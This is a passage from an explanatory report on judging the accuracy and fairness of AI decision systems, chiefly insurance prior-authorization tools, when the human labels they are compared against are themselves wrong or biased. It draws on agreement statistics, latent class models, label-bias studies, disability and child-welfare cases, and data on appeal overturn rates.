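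The kappa formula can also be used to detect shared errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* calculates kappa from whether each observer was right or wrong on each item, instead of from the answers themselves. A value of 0 then means that the errors fall on the same items no more often than chance predicts. In the table's example, the perfect AI would get 0, the AI that repeats half of the errors 0.62, and the exact copy 1, so a high value here is a warning that the AI shares the reference's errors. However, the evaluator has to know the right answers to calculate this version of kappa.

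*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends analysing the pattern of disagreements as well as reporting a single number. For an insurer, this could mean asking an expert to examine every case where the AI and the reviewer differed. The expert would find that the perfect AI was right in all 200 disputes. But this check would miss any error the AI and the reviewer shared, because they would agree on those cases, and with the exact copy the expert would have no cases to examine.

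### Agreement between humans is not a ceiling

An AI can agree with human reviewers more often than the reviewers agree with each other, so developers who treat the human agreement rate as the best that any system could achieve are mistaken. Two reviewers who each make independent errors in 20% of cases agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a perfect AI agrees with either reviewer on 80%.

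Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed that a model trained on noisy human labels can agree with the annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who usually, but not always, gave the more likely label. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels, half from each annotator, and then labelled 100 new cases that both annotators also labelled. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label, so its disagreements with an annotator came only from that annotator's randomness. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that exceeded agreement between annotators. They expected the model to lose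 its advantage if the annotators relied heavily on information that it lacked, as an insurance reviewer might after a phone call with the patient's doctor.

A system can also exceed the usual agreement between humans by learning the habits of the team that labelled its data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On one dataset, they exceeded the usual levels of agreement between experts. The paper attributes this to the dataset having been labelled by a single team, whose judgment a model can learn to replicate. That includes the team's mistakes, if they follow a pattern. So an AI that agrees with nurses more than they agree with one another may have averaged out their individual mistakes, or it may have learned their department's habits.

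High agreement among human reviewers is no better proof of accuracy than high agreement between humans and an AI, since reviewers can share a misreading. Even perfect consistency within one evaluator is little evidence of accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge whether simulated airline and shop assistants had handled customers' requests correctly. The model gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time.

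### Correcting for a known error rate

Sometimes an evaluator knows roughly how often the reference is wrong, perhaps because experts have re-examined a sample of old decisions. Choi and colleagues give a correction for this situation, which epidemiologists have long used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the share of the AI's decisions that are really correct. Humans mark a correct decision as correct with probability s, and mark an incorrect one as correct with probability α. The share that humans mark as correct is then

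r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

When the reference is an old decision, the AI's decision is marked as correct if it matches the human label. If reviewers are wrong in 20% of cases, whether or not the AI is right, then s is 0.8 and α is 0.2. For the AI that scored 77%, the correction gives (0.77 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 95%, which is its true accuracy.

The correction magnifies any uncertainty in its inputs. With these figures, a margin of ±3 points on the agreement rate becomes ±5 points on the estimated accuracy. If the evaluator believes that reviewers are wrong in 15% of cases when the true rate is 20%, the estimate drops from 95% to 89%. Scoring more of the AI's decisions narrows the margin on r but doesn't reduce errors in s and α. If s equals α, the labels carry no information about the AI's accuracy, so no correction is possible. If s and α are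 unknown, one human label per case isn't enough to estimate θ, but labels from several judges on the same cases may be, under further assumptions.

A bigger problem is that using the reviewers' overall error rate for s and α assumes they are just as likely to be wrong where the AI is right as where it is wrong. This assumption fails for an AI that has learned the reviewers' errors. For the AI that repeats half of them and scores 90%, the correction gives an accuracy of 117%, and for the exact copy it gives 133%. Both are impossible, so the evaluator can at least tell that something is wrong.

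Often there is no such warning. If an AI and the reviewers are each wrong in 20% of cases, and they share half of those errors, their agreement rate is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2, or 80%. The correction raises this to 100%, even though the AI is right in only 80% of cases.

Agreement can also rise without any copying if the same files are hard for both the reviewers and the AI. Suppose all errors fall in the hardest 40% of files, where reviewers are right half of the time and the AI is right seven times out of eight. Overall, the reviewers are still wrong in 20% of cases and the AI in 5%. Even if their errors are unrelated within the hard files, both are wrong in 2.5% of all cases instead of the 1% assumed in the correction. Agreement rises from 77% to 80%, and the corrected accuracy of the AI is again 100%.

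The formula still holds in these cases, but s and α now depend on the AI. For the AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, the human label matches half of its wrong decisions, so α is 0.5 instead of 0.2, and s is 0.875. With these values, the formula gives the correct accuracy of 80%. But finding them requires establishing the truth for a sample of the AI's own decisions, and if that sample is random, it shows the AI's accuracy without any correction. Choi and colleagues compared correcting a cheap AI judge with checking answers directly. Even under idealised conditions, correction needed fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on one benchmark and for none on another.

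An evaluator who knows only the human error rate and the agreement rate can still calculate the lowest and highest accuracy the AI could have. The AI's error rate is at least the difference between the human error rate and the disagreement rate, and at most their sum. With 20% human error and 77% agreement, and therefore 23% disagreement, the AI's accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. The correction's answer of 95% lies within that range, but there is no reason to prefer it to other values in the range without the independence assumption.

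### How often errors fall on the same cases

Several 2026 studies measured how far evaluators' errors are from independent. None comes from an insurer, and most concern language models that judge text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

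Kohli summarises the overlap with a formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Shared difficulty, measured by how much humans disagreed about an item, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

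Judges can be more accurate without their errors being more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three different companies, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At those rates, each model repeats roughly 60% of another's errors. Because that is more than half, scoring one of these models against another would slightly overstate its accuracy. The errors of weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the strong models.

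A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and asked three language models about the same cases. The language models gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

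These studies usually take their right answers from people. If the human label is wrong and two AIs both give the correct answer, the study records a shared error. This could account for part of Rao and Callison-Burch's result, because on the tests with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Hossain and colleagues checked for the problem by randomly flipping up to 10% of their reference labels, and the measured correlation in their main group of ten judges barely changed (from 0.208 to 0.226). That rules out random labeling mistakes as the main cause of the correlation, but not labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

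The overlap in errors between people and general-purpose AI models seems to be smaller, but not zero. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), an AI model was about as accurate as panels of three people (65.3% and 62.5%). Their errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. The panel and the model were both wrong on 21% to 22% of items, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and models detect synthetic legal evidence, and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models and 0.66 to 0.84 among the models.

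An insurer's AI that learned from the insurer's own reviewers probably resembles those reviewers more than a general-purpose model resembles a panel of strangers. The study closest to this situation is *False Confidence* (2026), in which Juni, Feragen and Parikh trained an AI to outline the bones and discs in neck scans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap, the AI's outlines scored 0.897 against outlines by experts and 0.973 against outlines by a second AI, which had learned from some of the same expert examples. The same outlines were scored both times, so the 0.076 difference came entirely from the choice of reference. Juni and colleagues attribute it to systematic errors shared by models that learn from overlapping data, which make the models resemble each other more than either resembles the truth.

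### When the labels are biased against one group

A fairness test like Anterior's, which compares how often the AI disagrees with reviewers across groups, can miss a bias that the AI learned from those reviewers. It can also make a fair AI look biased. An invented example shows both problems and how large the hidden difference can be.

Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 requests, of which 900 should be approved. Reviewers wrongly deny 45 entitled patients in group A and 180 in group B. An AI learns to repeat all of these denials, and wrongly denies another 45 entitled patients in each group. Everyone correctly denies the remaining 100 requests. The table compares this AI with a perfect one:

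| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Biased AI: agreement with reviewers** | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| **Biased AI: entitled patients denied** | 10% | 25% |
| **Perfect AI: agreement with reviewers** | 95.5% | 82% |
| **Perfect AI: entitled patients denied** | 0% | 0% |

The biased AI passes the fairness test with identical scores, although an entitled patient in group B is two and a half times as likely to be denied. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) calls this kind of false reassurance "wrongly perceived fairness". The perfect AI fails the test because it disagrees with the reviewers' unfair denials.

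A popular alternative is to compare, between groups, the share of reviewer-approved patients whom the AI also approves. This works if the reviewers' wrongful denials were random within each group, because the entitled patients they approved are then a representative sample of all entitled patients. The comparison fails if the AI has learned which patients the reviewers tend to deny wrongly. The biased AI approves 94.7% of the reviewer-approved patients in group A and 93.8% of those in group B, so it still looks fair.

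Hiding the patients' group from the AI may not prevent this. If the reviewers too often denied a treatment that mostly group B requests, the AI can learn to deny that treatment even without data on patients' groups. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that a model that perfectly predicts biased labels tends to inherit the bias to the extent that its other inputs reveal group membership. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a growing share of one group's positive labels to negative before training. The models became steadily less fair to that group, and even a small amount of label bias could do more harm than having too few examples of the group.

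An evaluator can compare approval rates without using the labels. The biased AI approves 81% of requests from group A and 67.5% of requests from group B, a gap that should worry the evaluator. But the gap shows bias only if the two groups are equally entitled to what they request, and the evaluator usually doesn't know whether they are.

Group differences disappeared in real data from Juni and colleagues' scans. When the AI was scored against the experts' outlines, the share of scans on which it did acceptably well differed by 4.4 percentage points between Black and white patients and by 4.8 points across age groups. When it was scored against the related AI's outlines, both differences were zero. The original differences were small enough to be chance (only about 20 of the 76 patients were Black), so their disappearance is not evidence of hidden discrimination. But the related AI's outlines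 also made the scores so uniform that a trivial difference by age in the average quality of the outlines became statistically significant.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for biased labels without a correct set to compare them with. The method finds places where a model's confident predictions differ from the labels it was given, then checks whether these differences are more common in one group and mostly in one direction. An insurer could similarly look for denials in group B where its AI confidently predicts approval. However, the model may be wrong, and if it has fully learned the reviewers' bias, its predictions will match their biased decisions and the method won't detect them.

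Another approach is to ask how much label bias would overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among people who were not rearrested, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. But rearrest is an imperfect label for reoffending, because police don't catch everyone, and for drug crimes in particular they arrest Black people at a much higher rate than surveys of drug use and dealing would suggest.

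Fogliato and colleagues therefore supposed that some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, and calculated the range of error rates that this would allow. If these hidden reoffenders made up 12% of white defendants, white and Black defendants would have the same rate of reoffending. At that rate, the gap between the tool's error rates for the two groups grew under most assumptions about which white defendants the police had missed, even though some commentators had blamed the gap on the difference in rearrest rates. They treated the arrest data for Black defendants as accurate, a simplification they call implausible but show how to relax.

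An evaluator can run the same kind of check on the insurance example. Judged by the reviewers' decisions, the biased AI wrongly denies 5.3% of entitled patients in group A and 6.3% in group B. The reviewers denied 280 requests from group B. If only a tenth of those denials were wrongful and the AI repeated all 28, its true wrongful denial rate for group B would be 9.8%, nearly twice the measured rate for group A.

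## Estimating error rates from several imperfect judges

Correcting an agreement rate requires at least a rough estimate of how often the reviewers are wrong, which insurers rarely have. But if several people or systems judge the same cases, an evaluator can sometimes estimate each one's error rate without having a trusted answer for any case.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses patient records, where many entries are subject to error. Its model estimates each observer's error rates even though nobody knows the patient's true condition. It is a *latent class model*, which assumes that every case has a hidden true answer and treats each judge's decision as a noisy sign of it.

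### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose an outside physician, an AI and a nurse each decide the same large set of requests without seeing one another's decisions. In this invented example, the physician and the AI agree on 74% of requests, the physician and the nurse on 66%, and the AI and the nurse on 62%. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, and that each judge is as likely to be wrong about a request that deserves approval as about one that doesn't.

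The physician already looks like the best of the three, because both pairs that include the physician agree more than the pair that doesn't. To put a number on this, define a judge's *edge* as twice the judge's accuracy minus 1, so that a coin flip has an edge of 0 and a perfect judge has an edge of 1. For two judges with unrelated errors,

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (one judge's edge) × (the other judge's edge)

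The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If we multiply the two products that involve the physician and divide by the third, the edges of the AI and the nurse cancel, leaving the square of the physician's edge: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The physician's edge is therefore 0.8, which means the physician is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the AI and 70% for the nurse.

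The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. In that case the physician would be right 10% of the time, the AI 20% and the nurse 30%, and their rates of agreement would be exactly the same. The evaluator can't rule this out from agreement alone, so has to assume that at least one of the judges is right more often than wrong, which is usually easy to accept.

The assumption that judges make both kinds of error equally often is harder to accept, since a cautious nurse may wrongly deny many requests and wrongly approve hardly any. Without it, each of three judges has two unknown error rates. The share of requests that deserve approval is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns in total. Three yes-or-no decisions can form eight patterns (all approve, only the nurse denies, and so on). The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely, which gives just enough equations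 for the seven unknowns.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, give the general count. With J judges there are 2^J − 1 free numbers and 2J + 1 unknowns:

| Judges | Free numbers in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two judges are too few with a single population, but Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates. Each population supplies three independent numbers, and the six numbers match the six unknowns: two error rates for each test and one disease rate for each population. This works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. An insurer could try it with two reviewers and two groups of patients, but it would have to assume that each reviewer's error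 rates are the same for both groups, and the evaluator may be trying to find out whether they are.

With many judges, solving the equations by hand is impractical. Dawid and Skene use the EM algorithm, which they describe as slow but sure. It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each judge disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. Suppose the physician approves a request that the AI and the nurse deny. A majority vote would deny it. But if half of all requests deserve approval and the physician is 90% accurate, the AI 80% and the nurse 70%, the odds in favour of approval are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96, so the physician's approval nearly balances the two denials.

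### When two judges share a bias

These estimates depend on *conditional independence*, which means that, given the truth about a request, whether one judge errs is unrelated to whether another does. Studies of language models as judges have mostly found that their errors are correlated, and even a modest overlap makes the estimates much less accurate.

In the example, the AI and the nurse should both be wrong on 6% of requests (20% × 30%). Suppose they are instead both wrong on 10%, perhaps because the AI learned from nurses like this one. Their accuracies haven't changed, but they now agree on 70% of requests instead of 62%. The same calculation then lowers the physician's estimated accuracy from 90% to 81% and raises the AI's from 80% to 89%. The AI now appears the most accurate of the three because it shares some of the nurse's mistakes.

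A stronger shared bias can replace the truth altogether. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients are entitled to what they request. The nurse and the AI both misread a clause about one kind of scan, and treat every request for it as one to deny, including 180 from entitled patients. The physician reads the clause correctly. Each judge also makes random slips on 5% of requests. The seven-unknown model would give these results:

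| | Entitled patients denied: truth | Entitled patients denied: model | Others approved: truth | Others approved: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nurse** | 23% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **AI** | 23% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Physician** | 5% | 5% | 5% | 63% |

The model takes the nurse's and the AI's reading of the policy as the hidden truth. It estimates that 72% of patients are entitled, when 90% are, and that the physician approves most of the requests that should be denied. It estimates overall accuracy at 95% for the nurse and the AI and 79% for the physician, which is the reverse of the true figures.

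The evaluator could not detect this problem from the data, because with three judges the model always has just enough unknowns to fit them perfectly. A fourth judge supplies six spare equations, which the evaluator can use to test the model, but the result depends on who the fourth judge is. If it is a second outside physician, the model will fail the test with enough data, because no single hidden answer can explain all four sets of decisions, though the test won't show which pair is right. If it is another nurse from the same department, the model will pass, and three judges will now outvote the physician.

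A consensus among AI models can still reveal mistakes in human labels. In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) had eight small language models classify 1,020 summaries of rheumatology trials by whether the treatment was a drug. Two human reviewers had already classified them, with a third to settle disagreements. At least four models contradicted the human answer in 88 cases, and a fourth reviewer rechecked these and changed 38 of the answers. By this count, 96.3% of the original human labels were correct. The true figure may well be lower, because nobody rechecked the summaries on which the humans and the models agreed. The consensus was also unreliable by itself, since the fourth reviewer kept the human answer in the other 50 cases, despite being able to read the models' reasons for rejecting it.

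### Consistency among hotline workers

Each call to the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reaches one worker, who decides whether a social worker should investigate. To help with this decision, the county built a tool that predicts whether the child will be removed from home. But the hotline workers care about any risk to the child, including risks the county could reduce while the family stays together.

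If workers almost never investigate a certain kind of call, nobody learns what happened to those children, and a model has no outcomes to learn from. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed treating the workers' decision as the correct label for such calls, assuming that experts who consistently decide the same way are probably right.

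*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extended this to calls that workers consistently do investigate. Only one worker decides each call, so the researchers had to infer consistency. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and selected calls where it gave one decision a probability of at least 95%. But one person on the night shift might handle nearly all calls of a certain kind, and then the model would have learned only that person's habits. They therefore calculated how much each prediction would change if a given worker's past decisions were given slightly more weight, and discarded predictions that depended on one or a few workers. They used the workers' decision as the label for the remaining calls, and removal from home within two years for all others.

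They tested this on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had any such tool. The records also showed whether the social worker found the report substantiated and whether the family was offered services, but the researchers did not give the models this information. A model trained only on removals often failed to prioritize families with substantiated reports or offers of services. Adding the workers' consistent decisions made the model considerably better at prioritizing these families and no worse at predicting removals, so the workers knew something that the removal data lacked.

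The assumption that consistency means correctness can't be tested on past decisions alone, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. They examined what happens when it is false by simulating 20 experts who decide which emergency patients need priority and who are biased against women. The table shows the probability that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing):

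| Simulated bias | Model trained on outcomes only | Model that also uses consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method works despite a severe bias if experts apply the bias inconsistently. When experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority, their decisions are not consistent enough to meet the 95% threshold, so the model doesn't copy them. But if every expert turns away all of these women, the decisions are perfectly consistent and the model learns the bias.

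De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether using expert decisions changes how often a model selects people from each group. In the simulation where all experts turned away all women, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points. But it also shifted by 10 to 21 points in simulations where the method did no harm, so a shift is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. For the hotline, the proportion of high-priority calls that involved a Black child hardly changed (48.8% without the workers' decisions and 50.0% with them). This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a bias present in both the outcome data and the workers' decisions.

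### When the applicant is the second judge

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people whose health prevents them from doing any substantial work for at least a year. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust estimated how often the SSA decides wrongly by using the applicants as a second judge. The Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, asks people whether their health limits their work, whether they applied for benefits, and what happened if they did.

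A disability award decision and a survey answer about disability are only two judges, too few to estimate error rates without a further assumption. A study reported in *Disability Insurance* (Low and Pistaferri, 2020) assumed that the survey answer measured true disability with only random error. Under this assumption, it estimated that more than 40% of the people receiving benefits were not truly limited in their work.

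That figure is weak evidence about the SSA's decisions. It describes everyone receiving benefits, and some of them may have been disabled when the SSA approved them and recovered later. Low and Pistaferri would expect the share of undeserving recipients to be higher in this population than among new awards. They also object that the survey relies on people's memory of their applications, and that in some years it asked about applications only if the person had reported a disability. In those years, the data left out anyone who received benefits without reporting a disability, which makes wrongful approvals look rarer than they are. These problems bias the estimate in different directions, so 40% could be too high or too low.

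The survey and the SSA may not be measuring the same thing. A warehouse worker with a bad back can truthfully say that health limits his work, and the SSA can correctly deny him benefits because he could do a desk job that suits his age, education and skills. People may also adjust their answers to fit their situation. Someone who lives on disability benefits has a reason to tell an interviewer that he is disabled. If he says so and isn't, the SSA and the survey make the same error.

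The assumption of random noise has its own problem. Egami and Shin point out that errors in a category can't behave like ordinary measurement noise. A scale may read a little high or low, but a survey can misrecord a disabled person only as not disabled. The errors could still cancel over the whole sample if equal numbers of people were misrecorded in each direction, but there is no particular reason to expect this.

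Low and Pistaferri avoided relying on memory by linking the survey answers to the SSA's records of applications and earnings. They found that women with a severe and permanent work limitation were 20 percentage points more likely to be refused than comparable men. The SSA more often concluded that these women could do some other job, though it was no less likely to accept that they had a health condition.

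Either the SSA was wrong about these women or their survey answers were wrong, and their later earnings offer some evidence about which. Among women the SSA refused, those who had reported a severe limitation went back to work much less often than those who had reported none. Refused men showed no such difference. Low and Pistaferri conclude that the SSA misjudged the women, which seems the more likely explanation. Still, earnings are not a fully independent third judge, because a woman who believes she can't work may say so in a survey and stop looking for a job, whether or not she is right.

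### Allowing for what the judges have in common

Egami and Shin published their method in August 2026 for social scientists who have AI models label thousands of documents and then analyse the labels as if they were correct. The method needs at least three sets of labels but no trusted answers. It also weakens the old independence assumption, requiring only that the judges' errors be unrelated among cases with the same true answer and the same recorded features, such as the file's length, language and difficulty. If long files confuse every judge, the method can allow for it because the evaluator knows which files are long. Each judge's error rates can also differ from one kind of file to another.

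Once the method has estimated those error rates, it doesn't simply pick the likeliest answer for each case, since the mistakes in those answers could distort any later analysis. It instead converts each judge's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for denial, into a score:

score = (decision − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of entitled patients whom the judge approves, and b is the share of other patients whom the judge approves. This is the correction for a known error rate, applied to one case at a time. If a judge approves 80% of entitled patients and 20% of the others, an approval scores 1.33 and a denial scores −0.33. Neither number means anything for a single patient, but the scores average exactly 1 over entitled patients and 0 over the rest. The method then combines the scores of three judges with a formula that would equal a majority vote if the judges were perfect:

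combined score = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

where M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the three scores. With this formula, a mistake in the estimated error rates of just one judge has no effect on the average. An insurer's evaluator could use the combined scores to estimate, with a margin of error, whether entitlement differs between two groups of patients.

In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, Egami and Shin compared their method with a majority vote among three sets of labels. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so 1.8% of the time with the majority vote and 94.8% with the new method. Even with 15 sets of labels, the majority vote reached only 54%. But Egami and Shin generated the errors to be independent in the required sense, so the simulation shows only that the method works when its assumption is true.

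They also tested the method on real data, where nobody knew whether the assumption held. Three AI models labelled 1,412 online complaints from China according to whether they accused local officials of wrongdoing. The aim was to estimate how such accusations affected whether a complaint was reported upwards. Experts' labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. Using one model's labels at a time gave anything from −1.87 to −0.39, and the new method gave −0.84. Over repeated resampling, its 95% intervals contained the experts' figure 86% of the time, far more often than with any single model (15% to 57%) but less than the intended 95%. Related errors may explain the shortfall, as two of the three models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

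Egami and Shin advise choosing judges likely to fail in different ways, such as models from different companies and people who can't see the models' answers. Judges that probably share errors can count as one group, and the method then needs three groups that are independent of one another. With four or more judges, the evaluator can also check whether different sets of three give the same result. Different results mean something is wrong, though the judges may still share a bias even when the results match. Other researchers avoid the independence assumption by estimating a range of possible values instead of a single one, but they still need outside information about how accurate each judge is. When independence is seriously in doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a few trusted labels.

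Recording more about each file would not solve the problem of the misread clause. Suppose the evaluator adds the type of scan to the data. Among requests for the affected scan, the nurse and the AI deny nearly everyone, entitled or not, with only random exceptions. Their errors within this group are independent, as the method requires, but their decisions give no information about who was entitled. The method needs three informative judges for every type of request, and for this scan only the physician is informative.

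## Appeals as a check on denials

An evaluator who suspects that a department's reviewers share a bias needs a decision from somebody outside the department. Appeals already provide one in some cases. When a patient or doctor appeals a denial, somebody decides the request again, so the records contain two decisions on the same request. But patients leave most denials unchallenged. If the evaluator uses appeals as the reference standard, counting a denial as wrong if an appeal reversed it and as right otherwise, most denials will count as right only because nobody appealed them.

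### From the insurer to the courtroom

Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that after the insurer rejected the appeal over Gene Lokken's nursing care, his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023.

An appeal to the insurer that issued the denial is an *internal appeal*. If it fails, the patient may be able to take an *external appeal* (also called external review) to an independent third party, and a court may come after that. The people who decide change along the way, and so does the evidence:

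| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | With what interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First decision** | The insurer's staff or a contractor | The request and its supporting documents | The insurer saves money by refusing |
| **Internal appeal** | The insurer again | The old file and anything the patient or doctor adds | The same, though an outsider may check the result |
| **External review** | An independent medical reviewer | Charts, notes and the insurer's reasons; the reviewer can ask for more | No stake in the payment |
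| **Court** | A judge or jury | Whatever bears on the legal claim | No stake, but the claim may not turn on whether the patient was entitled |

An insurer hearing an appeal against its own denial has an obvious reason to uphold it, but also a reason to reverse it. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, it must forward the case to an independent reviewer. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) points out that regulators want those reviewers to overturn few decisions. One measure in Medicare's star ratings of plans reflects this. An insurer that expects to lose the outside review may therefore do better to reverse the denial itself.

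Patients in many other plans have to request external review themselves, and few do. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace created under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Patients in these plans took about 4% of their failed internal appeals to external review. Many probably didn't know they could. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

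### How often appeals succeed

The *appeal rate* is the share of denials that patients or doctors appeal, and the *overturn rate* is the share of those appeals that reverse the denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives both rates for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed roughly 380,000 denials, while more than 3.6 million were never appealed.

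Overturn rates are higher still for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 19 Medicare Advantage insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of admission requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary in the Lokken lawsuit, handled half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, and the insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

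The 95% reversal rate for nursing facility denials probably reflects something about those denials, not just a willingness by insurers to give in to anyone who complains. The Inspector General's companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, shows that the same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The Inspector General asked Medicare to address whatever is going wrong in the first reviews.

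Marketplace insurers, by contrast, upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed in 2024. Patients appealed only about 0.3% of some 85 million denied claims. These denials are of a different kind, though, because they concern bills for treatment the patient has already had. Medical necessity accounted for only 5% of the reasons insurers gave, while administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, accounted for a quarter.

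Independent reviewers side with patients about half the time. *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports on a study of California, New York, Washington and Oregon, where reviewers' decisions bind the insurer. Reviewers there overturned 46% of 51,236 denials between 2019 and 2023. Healthcare Dive describes a later study of New York alone, which found that the overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025. New York supplied 33,259 of the four-state cases, so the two studies overlap heavily and confirm each other less than they might seem to.

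Overturn rates also vary widely by state and service around the average of about half. Reviewers overturned most denials in California but fewer than a third in Washington. In the four-state study, they overturned 7.3% of denials of genetic tests for melanoma and 54.8% of those for ovarian cancer. In New York, they overturned more than 78% of denials of home health care.

### Between 17% and 99%

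Suppose insurers deny 1,000 nursing facility admissions, and the Inspector General's rates of appeal and reversal apply. Patients and their doctors appeal 180 of the denials, and the insurers reverse 171 and uphold 9. Nobody appeals the other 820, so nobody learns what the insurers would have done with them. The number of denials that would fail on appeal could therefore be anywhere from 171 (17%), if the insurers would have upheld all 820, to 991 (99%), if they would have reversed them all.

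These are *bounds*, the lowest and highest values that the data allow without further assumptions. With an appeal rate a and an overturn rate r, they are

lowest = a × r

highest = a × r + (1 − a)

The gap between them is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate moves both bounds up but brings them no closer together. The table gives the bounds for insurers' own appeal decisions in three sets of denials:

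| | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Share of all denials that would fail on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nursing facility admission, June 2024** | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| **All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024** | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
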